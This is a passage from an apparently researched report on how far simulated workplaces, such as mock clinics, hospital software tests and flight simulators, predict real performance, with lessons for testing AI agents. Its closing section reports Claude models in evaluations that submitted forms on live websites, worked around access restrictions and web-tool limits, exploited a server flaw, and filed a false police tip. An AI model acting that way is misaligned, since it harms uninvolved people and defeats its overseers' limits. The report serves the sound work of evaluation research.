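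These results may also overstate the improvement in care. The doctors judged each visit from its written record, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked the right question but didn't write it down would look worse than one who did. Pairs of doctors rating the same record also agreed only somewhat more often than chance about whether it contained an error. Care also took longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes per visit compared with 13.0 without it.

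### The randomised trial

A trial led by researchers outside Penda began four days after the rollout study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or being harmed by an error such as a missed diagnosis.

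Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reverses the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic saw 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. The researchers estimate the tool's effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

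This doesn't contradict the earlier reduction in errors. The expert panel again gave higher ratings to the records of clinicians with the tool, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. But most primary care patients get better within two weeks anyway, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult during the earlier rollout, which would make the groups more alike. A rare success can matter greatly to a patient without changing these averages. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

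A mock clinic can show whether clinicians choose better treatments, but it also can't show whether fewer errors lead to better health, because invented patients can't recover or get worse. Evidence for that link has to come from elsewhere.

The trial also examined how clinicians responded to red alerts when they had no added incentive to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged 92% to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4% of cases, so they must have found many of the partial responses inadequate too. Clinicians in this trial mainly erred by relying too little on good advice, unlike those using the mock inbox, who relied too much on bad drafts.

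### Harmful advice that reached the record

The original version of AI Consult was audited for bad advice, unlike the tools in the live studies of patient messages. In an early internal check, Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases. One had too little documentation to judge, and the team rated none of the other 99 responses as harmful, which helped persuade Penda to continue. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda was still using the original version, and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%).

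The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a random sample of 99 would contain no harmful responses only about once in 3,000 tries. More probably, the later reviewers applied a stricter standard, or the cases or the tool had changed. Developers who rely on their own staff to judge safety should be wary of a perfect result.

Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the clinician's final notes. This is the closest result from live clinics to the mock inbox test, where doctors missed two thirds of faulty drafts. The similarity is some reason to take the simulated figure seriously, though the tools, countries and clinicians were all different. A clinician may sometimes have intended the harmful treatment anyway, and an entry in the notes doesn't show that the patient came to harm. The tool also did some good, since in 118 visits clinicians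 fully removed a risk that had been in their initial notes.

### Which failures a mock clinic could reproduce

None of these studies included a mock clinic alongside the live one, so the following table is this report's inference from how each problem arose.

| Problem in live use | Could a mock clinic reproduce it? | What the test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians accept harmful advice | Yes | Planted errors, including plausible omissions |
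| Clinicians spend time reading drafts they don't use | Yes | A full inbox and freedom to ignore the drafts |
| Advice arrives after the patient has left the room | Yes | Several patients in a row, with notes written as usual |
| The tool asks for tests the clinic can't do | Yes | The clinic's actual tests, medicines and routines |
| The software doesn't reliably show an alert | Partly | The same software and computers as the clinic |
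| Responses slow down when many people use the tool | Not with a few clinicians | Artificial traffic equal to all the clinics' combined |
| Photographs are too poor to grade | Only on site | The clinic's own camera, room and staff |
| A referred patient can't easily get to the hospital | No | Real patients, followed after the visit |
| Clinicians pay more or less attention to alerts over time | Only their first reactions | Weeks or months of use |

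Referring nearly a third of patients likely caused the problem with referrals, which the Thai accuracy study didn't count as a failure. Several other rows depend on how carefully someone builds the test. Penda's clinicians know which tests their laboratory can run, so a mock clinic designed with them could include that limit, while one designed abroad from a medical textbook probably wouldn't.

Testers can often find problems with local equipment without a mock clinic. Engineers could have found the slow responses without involving clinicians, by simulating the number of simultaneous requests expected from all the clinics. Photographing a few dozen volunteers in a Thai clinic would give a rough idea of how many images were ungradable. Both tests would be cheaper than a full simulation, but someone has to suspect the problem first, and Penda discovered the slowness only by watching people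 at work.

The effects of months of use are the hardest to reproduce, so a short test can make a tool look worse or better than it proves over time. A one-day simulation of AI Consult might have resembled the first month, when clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as those without it. Penda might then reasonably have abandoned a tool that later reduced errors. But the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved slipped back towards the end of the coaching period, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had generally stopped engaging with the tool.

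## How well clinical simulation predicts performance with patients

Several teams have compared the results of hospital simulations with what happened in real care. They tested how well simulation predicts three different things: how well a doctor will treat patients, how often a hospital's prescribing software will let a dangerous order through, and what hazards a new ward will have, such as a door that blocks the way to a resuscitation room. Simulation could predict one of these well and another poorly, so each needs its own evidence.

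### Doctors scored in simulation and at work

*Linking Simulation-Based Educational Assessments and Patient-Related Outcomes* (Brydges, Hatala and colleagues, 2015) combined 33 studies that compared people's scores in simulation with measurements from their real work. The studies covered 1,203 people, mostly doctors in specialist training. The meta-analysis reports the results as correlations, where 1 means the two measures rise together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

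Simulation scores had a pooled correlation of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.62) with how clinicians behaved with patients and 0.44 (0.15 to 0.66) with the time they took. The correlation with patient outcomes was only 0.24 (−0.02 to 0.47) across five studies, which is compatible with no relationship.

A weaker link with patient outcomes is expected, because a patient's recovery also depends on the illness and on everyone else involved. Similarly, in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, treatment plans were rated better, but there was no clear change in treatment failures. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* also describes the evidence that simulation training improves patient outcomes as limited, although whether training works is a separate question from whether a score predicts anything.

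A correlation of 0.51 is useful for research but rather weak for deciding about one person. Suppose 20 of 100 clinicians are not yet good enough to work alone, and an examiner fails the 20 with the lowest simulation scores. If scores in simulation and scores with patients both follow a bell curve, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Correlation between simulation and work | Weak clinicians who fail | Weak clinicians who pass | Good clinicians who fail |
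|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better than a lottery) | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.24 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.51 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.63 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose an examiner tests 100 clinicians in simulation, 20 of whom are weak, and fails the 20 with the lowest scores. If simulation scores have a correlation of 0.51 with performance with patients, the examiner catches more than twice as many weak clinicians as random selection would, but still passes more than half of them. Failing 40 people instead of 20 would catch 14 of the 20 weak clinicians, but would also fail 26 of the 80 good ones. Brydges and colleagues conclude that simulation could replace assessment at work only for selected procedural skills, using scoring tools backed by established evidence.

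Resuscitation is harder to score than a single procedure. *Simulation versus real-world performance* (Weersink, Hall and colleagues, 2019) compared emergency medicine residents' scores in simulated and real resuscitations at a Canadian teaching hospital. Each simulated exam had two cases, with actors playing the nurse and the respiratory technologist. In the emergency department, supervisors scored between one and nine real resuscitations per resident. They used the same form as in the simulated exams, rating how far they would trust the resident to work without supervision.

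The correlation was 0.63, but only 17 of the 28 residents had enough data to include, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85. The group also ranged from first-year to fifth-year residents. Fifth-years would probably do better than first-years on any sensible test, so part of the correlation may reflect seniority. The correlation could well be lower among residents in the same year, whom an examiner most needs to tell apart.

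The study may also understate how good the simulation was. The real cases differed from the simulated ones, and scores given at work are an unreliable standard. Even in simulation, a rater in the room and a rater watching a video of the same performance agreed only moderately. On one case, the first gave an average of 3.87 and the second 2.93. If the scores at work were equally noisy, no simulation could have predicted them very closely.

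Residents averaged 4.19 at work, compared with 3.33 in the first simulated exam and 3.98 in the second. This doesn't necessarily mean that they performed better with real patients, because residents and their supervisors chose which real cases to score. Weersink and colleagues suspect that they chose flattering ones, and recommend using assessments from both settings for important decisions about a resident's progress.

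These correlations are decent evidence that simulation has relative validity for ranking clinicians. But a developer testing an AI drafting tool mostly wants to know how many bad drafts nurses in general will send, and the correlations don't measure that. A correlation could be perfect even if every nurse were twice as careful in the simulation as at work.

### Dangerous orders for invented patients

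The best-known test of hospital software with invented patients comes from the Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that publishes hospital safety results. Most doctors in American hospitals prescribe by computer, and the software should warn them if, for example, they order a drug the patient is allergic to. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* describes the test as imitating a physician writing orders for actual patients.

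A hospital receives 10 to 14 invented patients, each with an age, weight, diagnosis, allergies and relevant laboratory results. Staff enter them into the hospital's everyday software. Licensed prescribers then place test orders, many of them dangerous, and write down any warnings they get. The score is the share of test orders for which the software gave the right warning, excluding orders the system cannot accept. Each hospital gets a slightly different set, which makes it harder to prepare for particular questions. The Leapfrog Group's *Prepare for CPOE Tool* requires, as one part of its standard, warnings for at least 60% of frequent serious medication errors.

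This test is closer to a benchmark than to a mock clinic. Prescribers take part, but they only enter the orders and note the warnings, so it can't show whether a busy doctor would read a warning or dismiss it. Its strength is that it runs on the hospital's own software and settings.

Leung and colleagues compared the scores with actual harm in a 2013 study of 1,000 adult admissions to five community hospitals. They counted preventable adverse drug events, meaning injuries from medication that better care would have avoided. Each 5-point increase in a hospital's score was associated with a 43% lower rate of these events (confidence interval 12% to 63%), or about four fewer per 100 admissions.

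This evidence is valuable because few tests in this field have been compared with real harm, but it is easy to read too much into it. The study included 1,000 patients but only five hospitals, so it had only five scores. A hospital that sets up its warnings carefully probably does other things carefully too, and those could also reduce harm. An effect this large is also hard to believe across the whole scale. If each 5 points cut harm by 43%, a hospital that scored 20 points higher would have 89% less harm.

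Leung and colleagues also found no statistically significant relationship when they added potential adverse drug events, which are errors that could have caused harm but didn't. This is odd, because a missing warning should lead to near misses as well as injuries. The study may have been too small to detect the relationship, or the link with actual injuries may be partly due to chance. The researchers measured scores and harm over the same general period, so they showed an association but did not test whether scores predict later harm.

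Newer work has added little about harm but a lot about what determines the scores. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, studied one commercial product, a database of drug rules that hospitals connect to their prescribing software. The product scored 94% with every warning switched on, before installation in any hospital. The hospitals that used it in 2018 averaged 65.7%, with individual scores ranging from 24.2% to 100%.

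| Type of order | Product before installation | Average in hospitals, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Two drugs that interact | 100% | 78.0% |
| Drug given by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Orders that could kill the patient | 100% | 81.2% |

Hospitals had adjusted the database, for instance by showing only the most severe drug interactions, because doctors who see too many warnings stop reading them. The brand of prescribing software used with the database explained almost none of the variation in scores. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the database, which benefits if local settings are found to be the problem. But the hospital scores come from Leapfrog's test, and they vary far too much for a single product to be responsible. In preliminary results from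 2024, 16 hospitals in one chain with the same software and database scored from 26% to 89%.

A developer could therefore test a product thoroughly and still learn little about how it will behave in a particular hospital. Even a test in that hospital can overestimate how well the product will work, because the records of invented patients already contain the relevant facts. A warning about drugs that damage a fetus works only if someone has recorded the pregnancy, and Co and colleagues report that most hospitals struggle to keep that information accurate. The ibuprofen example involves a similar problem, since warfarin was missing from the medication list.

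The score measures how many unsafe orders the software detects, so a hospital could raise it without making patients safer, by switching on warnings that its doctors then ignore. Co and colleagues did not compare scores with harm to patients, and they still cite the study of five hospitals for that link.

### Watching clinicians use software before its release

Testers have to watch people use the software to find out what they do with it. *Predicting Changes in Workflow Resulting from Healthcare Information Systems* (Kushniruk, Borycki and colleagues, 2006) describes a test of this kind on a new medication system for a teaching hospital. Sixteen doctors and nurses looked up which drugs to give, scanned a bar code on a manikin's wristband, hung bags of intravenous medication and recorded what they had given. The researchers filmed them, recorded their screens and interviewed them afterwards.

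With the old paper charts, a nurse could check and prepare several drugs together. The new system forced staff to finish one drug before starting the next, and each drug meant walking between the computer and the patient four times. This was fine for one or two drugs and might even have made mistakes less likely. When the researchers gave participants longer lists of drugs and less time, the procedure became tedious and stressful. Kushniruk and colleagues predicted that staff would bypass the system in emergencies, which its designers had not anticipated.

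Automatic tests of the software would not have revealed this concern, since the system recorded each drug as intended. The researchers found it only because they varied the workload; with two drugs per patient, the system would have looked good. Participants also said they couldn't record a drug while a colleague had the same patient's record open. Testers could easily miss that problem if each participant worked alone on a separate record.

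The study's main weakness is that it ends before release. Kushniruk and colleagues do not report whether staff on the wards bypassed the system, so the result is a plausible prediction that nobody has confirmed. Their study of a handheld prescribing application, described earlier, has the same limitation. Researchers can also use error rates from such sessions in a computer model to estimate how a design change would affect them, but the estimates can be no more reliable than the sessions.

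According to *From Usability Testing to Clinical Simulations* (Kushniruk, Nohr and colleagues, 2013), the Capital Region of Denmark has required clinical simulation since 2011 before hospitals introduce any system that changes clinical work. The region's laboratory has 13 rooms on the top floor of a Copenhagen hospital, including an operating theatre and intensive care units. Preparing a test takes a lot of work, but the doctors and nurses who take part often spend no more than a couple of hours on it.

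When the paper was written, the region was about to use the laboratory to compare three record systems, with 18 doctors and nurses working through 12 scenarios over ten days. Comparing those assessments with the chosen system's later performance on the wards would have been very informative, though only about that system. The paper also cites savings of five to ten times the cost of a small usability study. Those savings support finding problems early, but they don't show what share of the problems such a study finds.

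### Rehearsals that look for hazards

Hospital staff also rehearse emergencies in the wards where they will treat patients, using the real equipment, and then discuss what got in their way. Researchers call this in situ simulation. They call the hazards it exposes latent safety threats because these can go unnoticed until a real emergency.

Rehearsals in new buildings uncover many hazards. *Making a move (2023)* reports 118 from eight sessions before a children's trauma centre opened a new emergency department, and *Interprofessional Collaboration in Building In Situ Simulations to Identify Threats* reports 89 from six four-hour sessions in a new neonatal unit. Both averaged about 15 per session. In the neonatal unit, the open doors of a birthing room blocked access to the room for stabilising infants, and portable devices did not receive alarms. The hospital resolved 76% of the unit's hazards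 before moving in. *Proactive patient safety*, on another new hospital, lists faulty lifts and communication devices that didn't work.

Many of these hazards are hard to dispute. A lift that doesn't work in a rehearsal won't work for a patient either, so a hospital can justify repairing it without showing that simulation results correlate with results for patients. But the number of hazards recorded per session is a poor measure of how well a rehearsal works, because it depends heavily on what people choose to write down. In hospitals already in use, one programme described below recorded one hazard for every four or five courses, and another recorded about 13 per course.

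Only a few researchers have checked what happened after the simulation. Sarwal, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Approach to In Situ Simulation to Identify Latent Safety Threats*, found and addressed 70 hazards before a 24-bed intensive care unit opened, then surveyed for missed ones for two years and found two. The share of real hazards that the simulation caught is unknown, because the hospital addressed the 70 before anyone could see which would have caused trouble. If all of them would have, the catch rate was 70 out of 72, or 97%, but if only six would have, it was six out of eight, or 75%. The follow-up does show that few new hazards came to light in the unit, which is what its managers cared about.

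*Mitigating Latent Threats Identified through an Embedded In Situ Simulation Program* (Knight, MacGloin and colleagues, 2018) offers the most direct comparison with real incidents. It reviews seven years of rehearsals in a children's intensive care unit in London. The 201 courses identified 44 hazards, which the paper compares with 1,946 incident reports from the same unit, including those from the year before the rehearsals began.

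Only 24 of the incidents, about 1%, resembled a hazard from a rehearsal, and only 10 of the 44 hazards, or 23%, appeared in an incident report. Both figures understate how well the rehearsals predicted real problems. Many of the incidents, such as spilled controlled drugs and mistakes in drug records, were things that an emergency rehearsal was never meant to find. Staff also report only a minority of incidents, and the hospital had acted on the hazards, which may have prevented some incidents.

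Knight and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that rehearsals reveal hazards that incident reports miss. This is clearly right for some hazards. In one rehearsal, staff did not know how to use the defibrillator, which people tend not to mention in incident reports. It is just as possible that other hazards would never have hurt anyone, and the data don't show which explanation is right. Some of the overlap is also less impressive than it looks, because several of the matching incidents happened before the rehearsal and the scenarios were based on real events.

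A few individual cases are more persuasive than the totals. In a rehearsal of catastrophic bleeding, someone collected the wrong blood and staff checked the patient's identity against the wrong document. Later, a real child received blood intended for another child. In another rehearsal, the unit had run out of a type of carbon dioxide monitoring line. The hospital changed how it ordered stock, but staff later reported three similar shortages. These cases show that events that seem unlikely in a simulation can happen with real patients, and that changing a procedure doesn't always fix the problem.

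*Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* (Weller, Fahey-Williams and colleagues, 2025) followed up 278 hazards found during rehearsals in 15 New Zealand hospitals. After three months, the hospitals had resolved 28% of them, including nearly half of the equipment problems but only 12% of the teamwork problems. They were not significantly more likely to resolve the hazards that the researchers rated most dangerous. The true rate may be lower than 28%, since local organisers supplied follow-up reports for only 20 of 67 courses.

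Leaving hazards unresolved is bad for patients, but it lets researchers check whether those hazards lead to incidents, which they can't do once a hazard is fixed. If hospitals leave 200 hazards unresolved anyway, researchers could track them and count how many later contribute to an incident, without asking anyone to withhold a repair. Weller and colleagues did most of the groundwork for such a study by recording whether hospitals resolved each hazard, but they did not match the hazards to incidents.

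### Applying this to AI agents

None of these studies tested an AI agent, so anything they imply about agents is inference. The finding about local settings probably applies best. If the score for a fixed set of drug rules can fall from 94% to 66% between the supplier and the ward, an agent that depends on a clinic's medication lists, message formats and staff routines could lose at least as much. A simulated workplace should therefore use the clinic's own software and settings wherever possible. The findings about hazards in the surroundings should also apply to agents, since a locked patient record obstructs a nurse whether or not the software contains AI.

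The correlations found for clinicians apply much less well to AI agents, because they compare many people with one another, while a developer usually has a single agent. An equivalent study would put perhaps 30 agents through the same simulation and then follow all of them in live use. The closest example so far is Nubank's comparison of four versions of its customer service agent, which involved simulated customers.

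Drug rules also give the same warning every time someone enters the same order under the same settings, but an agent may not, as the repeated runs in the simulated office showed. Suppose a clinic's agent overlooks a dangerous drug combination in 5% of runs, and 20 nurses each see it handle that case once. There is about a 36% chance that the mistake never occurs in the test, and then the testers would not learn whether nurses would catch it.

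A sensible workaround is to run the agent hundreds of times without nurses, then show the nurses its worst replies. The doctors in the mock inbox similarly saw fixed drafts. This method works less well for an agent that carries out a series of actions, because recorded actions can't change when a nurse interrupts or corrects the agent.

Agents can also change faster than people. The Canadian residents improved noticeably between two exams six months apart, but a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight. Findings about which mistakes the agent makes could then be out of date immediately. Other findings would still apply. A new model won't fix a slow network, and if nurses stop opening the chart after an hour of good drafts, it probably won't change that much either.

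Co and colleagues expect AI to make prescribing support more variable, because AI depends on local data and can drift as the data change. They recommend testing it in each hospital at least once a year, perhaps more often, with something like the Leapfrog test. A clinic using an agent could reasonably repeat a set of invented cases after every update, since this takes little staff time. It could also bring nurses back for more testing when the agent's mistakes or screens have changed.

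## Flight simulators and the kinds of realism that matter

A clinic that builds a mock workplace has to decide which parts of the real one to copy. Airlines have faced the same high-stakes decision for decades. Bürki-Cohen (2003) explains in *Evidence for the Need of Realistic Radio Communications* that American airline pilots can complete certain kinds of training and certification entirely in a simulator before they fly under supervision with paying passengers.

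### How much flying a simulator saves

To measure whether simulator practice carries over to an aircraft, researchers can train one group of pilots partly in a simulator and another only in the aircraft. They then count the flight hours each group needs to reach the same standard. The transfer-effectiveness ratio is the flight hours saved divided by the simulator hours spent.

Suppose student pilots need 50 flight hours without a simulator, and 44 if they first spend 10 hours in one. Each simulator hour saves an average of 0.6 flight hours, so the simulator saves money if an hour in it costs less than 60% of an hour in the aircraft. Now suppose another 10 simulator hours bring the flight hours down to 42. The average saving over all 20 hours is 0.4 flight hours, but the second 10 saved only 0.2 each. If a simulator hour costs 30% of a flight hour, the 20 hours save money overall, even though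 the second 10 cost more than they save.

Simulator practice generally carries over to real aircraft. Hays and colleagues (1992) found 247 reports on flight simulation and identified 26 experiments with enough data for a meta-analysis. In the 19 experiments on jets, pilots who trained in both a simulator and an aircraft consistently did better than those who trained only in an aircraft. The seven experiments on helicopters were too few for a firm conclusion.

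This kind of experiment is much harder with airliners because they are expensive to fly and some emergencies are too dangerous to practise in the air. Zaal, Schroeder and Chung wrote in *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator* that no study had followed pilots from different kinds of simulator training into a commercial airliner. Researchers instead give the final test in the most realistic simulator available, so most of the evidence about airline simulators comes from other simulators.

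### Whether the simulator has to move

The longest dispute about realism is about whether simulators need to move. About 80% of the roughly 800 training devices approved by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can move in all six directions. The Regional Airline Association, whose members pay for simulator time, argued in 2008 that full motion adds 25% to the rental price and that cheaper simulators would give pilots better access to training. The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, opposed any use of motionless simulators for the regular training and checking of airline pilots.

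Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman review both positions in *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation*. The union mainly argues that pilots in a motionless simulator adapt to the lack of motion, so their performance there may not show how well they fly a real aircraft. It also argues that the inner ear registers a sudden movement sooner than the eyes. The reviewers accept that motion gives pilots a slightly earlier warning. But pilots also learn to trust their instruments over bodily sensations, which can be dangerously misleading in a long turn. No training platform can reproduce the sustained forces that cause those illusions.

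The FAA sponsored four experiments on whether simulator motion affects pilot training. In the first three, researchers trained one group of pilots with the simulator's motion platform on and another with it off. They then tested both groups with it on, as a stand-in for the aircraft. They chose emergencies in which motion should matter most, such as an engine failing during takeoff, and did not tell the pilots what they were studying.

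The second experiment involved 40 Boeing 747 pilots. In the first session, pilots who flew with motion responded to an engine failure on the rudder pedals 0.4 seconds sooner than those who flew without it. The difference disappeared once everyone flew with motion, so the pilots had not needed motion during training to make use of it later. The group trained without motion stayed slightly closer to the correct path when landing. In the third experiment, with 49 newly hired pilots, those trained with motion controlled their airspeed somewhat better in the final test.

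The researchers recorded nearly 80 measures of flying. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about four would appear to differ by chance, so a few small differences in either direction mean little. In the fourth experiment, a simulator with only moving seats and vibration prepared inexperienced pilots about as well as one with a full platform.

Bürki-Cohen worked on all four experiments, so the review is hardly neutral. De Winter, Dodou and Mulder's (2012) meta-analysis is broader, covering 24 studies. The table shows its effect sizes, as Bürki-Cohen and colleagues report them. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The last column converts each effect size into the share of pilots trained without motion whom the average motion-trained pilot would outperform, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves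 with the same spread.

| Studies compared | Effect size of motion | Share outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced pilots | −0.01 | 50% |
| Manoeuvres that the pilot starts | 0.07 | 53% |
| Sudden disturbances, such as a gust | 0.84 | 80% |
| Helicopter flying | 0.86 | 81% |
| Final test in a real aircraft | 0.10 | 54% |
| Final test in a simulator with the same motion as in training | 1.19 | 88% |

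Motion seems to help with sudden disturbances and with helicopters, which are less stable than airliners. The result for experienced pilots is surprising because studies of them tended to involve disturbances, where motion should help most.

The last two rows suggest that testing people in a simulator can overstate the benefits of training. Training with motion looked very useful when the final test was in a similar simulator, but had no significant effect when the test was in an aircraft. The difference may partly reflect the tasks, since researchers can't create the worst disturbances in a real aircraft. The studies also go back to the 1960s and used very different equipment.

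Zaal and colleagues used a NASA simulator with about ten times as much movement as an ordinary one. They trained 61 pilots with no motion, weak motion, stronger motion or the simulator's full motion, then tested everyone with full motion. While recovering from a stall, pilots trained with weak or no motion typically set off another stall warning, unlike those trained with stronger or full motion. But after an engine failure on takeoff, pilots trained without motion responded in 1.58 seconds on average, compared with 2.05 seconds for those trained with full motion, possibly because they had learned to make better use of what they could see.

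Five of the study's 17 measures differed significantly between the groups, compared with about one expected by chance. Training with motion therefore probably has real effects, but they can be good or bad depending on the task. None of the pilots had flown large airliners before, so the results may not apply to experienced airline crews.

### Simple models in medical training

Medical schools face a similar choice between simple models and expensive, lifelike ones. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012) reviewed 24 studies that compared the two for teaching heart sounds, basic surgical skills and critical care. Practice on either kind of model was better than none. Lifelike models improved performance by 1–2% more on average, and nearly all the studies found no significant difference. Small studies can miss a real difference, but an average gain this small is little reason for a school to pay much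 more for a lifelike model.

Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014) argue that medical educators should stop using the word "fidelity" because it combines two separate qualities. They propose "physical resemblance" for how much a simulator looks and feels like a patient, and "functional task alignment" for how well it matches the demands of the real task. These correspond closely to physical and functional fidelity. A foam pad doesn't look like a patient, but a student stitching it can practise many of the same hand movements. A school that uses one word for both qualities could buy a more lifelike manikin and wrongly assume its students will learn more.

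### Using a simulator as a test

Nearly all of this evidence concerns training, where learners can adapt later to whatever the simulator left out, which they can't do during a test. If an examiner had tested the 747 pilots with the motion platform off, they would have reacted about 0.4 seconds more slowly than with it on, even though motion made no lasting difference to their training. A Delft University of Technology thesis, *Objective Evaluation of Flight Simulator Motion Cueing Fidelity Through a Cybernetic Approach*, also reports that changing a simulator's motion changes how pilots control it. So the conclusion that motion is often unnecessary for training doesn't fully apply to testing.

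In that case, the missing motion would make pilots look worse than they are. Leaving out something that makes the job harder is more dangerous, because the test will then make people look better than they are. Radio traffic, for example, makes flying harder because airline pilots listen constantly for their own call sign among messages to other aircraft, and controllers interrupt them with new instructions. Bürki-Cohen surveyed 29 instructors and examiners and found that most played the controller while also running the simulator and observing the pilots. Only 28% simulated messages both to and from other aircraft. The instructors and examiners rated the pilots' workload as lower in the simulator than in the air.

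Bürki-Cohen then examined 93 incident reports from pilots' first supervised flights with passengers. Radio communication, which the simulator sessions had largely left out, contributed to 87% of the incidents and was the main factor in 72%. The latter group included 25 cases of flying at the wrong altitude or breaking an altitude restriction, six of entering a runway without permission, and three of approaching or landing at the wrong airport.

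The reports don't show how many of the incidents a more realistic simulator would have revealed or prevented. They cover only flights on which something went wrong, and Bürki-Cohen had no comparison with pilots' later flights. Since pilots use the radio on every flight, the radio would probably appear in many reports anyway. Bürki-Cohen cites better evidence of cause and effect from an experiment by Latorella (1996), in which interruptions from air traffic control significantly increased airline pilots' errors in following procedures.

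A high score in a simulator can also reflect skill specific to the simulator. Gopher, Weil and Bareket (1994) trained two groups of pilots with a computer game that looked nothing like a cockpit but required them to manage several tasks at once. Practice with the game improved their real flying, and the Israeli Air Force adopted the game. One group spent part of its training on separate components of the game and scored significantly higher, but flew no better than the other group.

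Missing cues can matter far more than they did in these experiments. Boeing, for example, tested the 737 MAX without the alarms that would sound in a real cockpit.

### What to copy in a workplace for an AI agent

None of these studies involved AI agents, so the table below is an inference from them and from the clinical tests described earlier. Its examples come from the clinic where a nurse checks an agent's reply about ibuprofen.

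| Part of the workplace | Failure that could go unnoticed without it | How to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | The nurse loses track and sends a draft without checking it | Phone calls and questions timed from a real morning |
| Workload | The nurse stops opening the chart after an hour | A full queue and a normal deadline |
| Messy records | The agent relies on a medication list that lacks the warfarin | Invented records with as many gaps and errors as real ones |
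| Colleagues | A hurried doctor persuades the nurse to accept a bad draft | Staff playing scripted colleagues |
| Visual likeness | The nurse overlooks a warning that is hard to see on the clinic's screens | The clinic's own screens and software |

The kinds of realism in the first four rows will usually matter more than an accurate copy of the room. Without them, the agent or the nurse has an easier job than in live use, so the test is likely to be too reassuring. For example, the mock intensive care ward had a realistic manikin but no competing demands. Kushniruk and colleagues discovered how tedious a medication system could be only after they increased the workload.

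Visual likeness matters when it affects what people can see, hear or reach. A photograph of a patient's eye may be unusable because the room is too bright, and a door can block the way to a resuscitation room. Testers could first identify the physical details the task depends on, then leave out the rest.

Realistic interruptions needn't be expensive either. The cargo airline UPS gave instructors a CD of real radio recordings to play when they needed them. A company representative told Bürki-Cohen that the CD covered about 80% of the controllers' messages and all the background conversation. United Airlines built a system that played recorded messages automatically according to the simulated aircraft's position, but it was costly to maintain and couldn't always adapt when crews did something slightly different. A clinic could do something similar to UPS by recording when calls and questions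 arrive on an ordinary morning, then having staff repeat them with invented details.

Testers also have to leave interruptions in even when they are inconvenient. Some airline simulators could generate background radio traffic, but instructors often left it off. Some instructors complained that it interrupted cockpit conversations and that they couldn't stop it. Bürki-Cohen points out that this may be just what happens on a real flight. Someone running a mock clinic could easily make the same mistake by holding back a phone call until the nurse has finished checking a draft.

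The agent needs a realistic workplace too. A polished copy of the clinic's website is of little use if the agent's tools or permissions differ from those it will have after release. In OpenAI's replay study, most of the largest forecasting errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live product.

### When a realistic test reaches the real world

The live internet is the most realistic place to test an agent that uses websites, but the agent's mistakes there can affect people who have nothing to do with the test. Anthropic reported several such cases involving its Claude models in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The models submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. They also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening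 services to get past limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never passed on for investigation. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

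Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, sign in to or register on a site, type in personal details or make destructive submissions, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Testers can't easily list every harmful action in advance, especially when they don't know which pages the agent will visit.

A copy of the page with a disconnected form could have revealed the same failure without sending anything to the police. But a test designer might never have thought to include a homicide tip form. By selecting pages at random from the live web, Anthropic probably got a more varied test than it would have written itself.

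Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a sensible precaution, but agents that customers use can still reach live websites, so failures that depend on those sites may now be more likely to first appear after release.

Models can also gain internet access by accident during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes incidents during earlier cybersecurity tests. In one, another organisation misconfigured the test environment, giving the model internet access. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took unauthorised actions.

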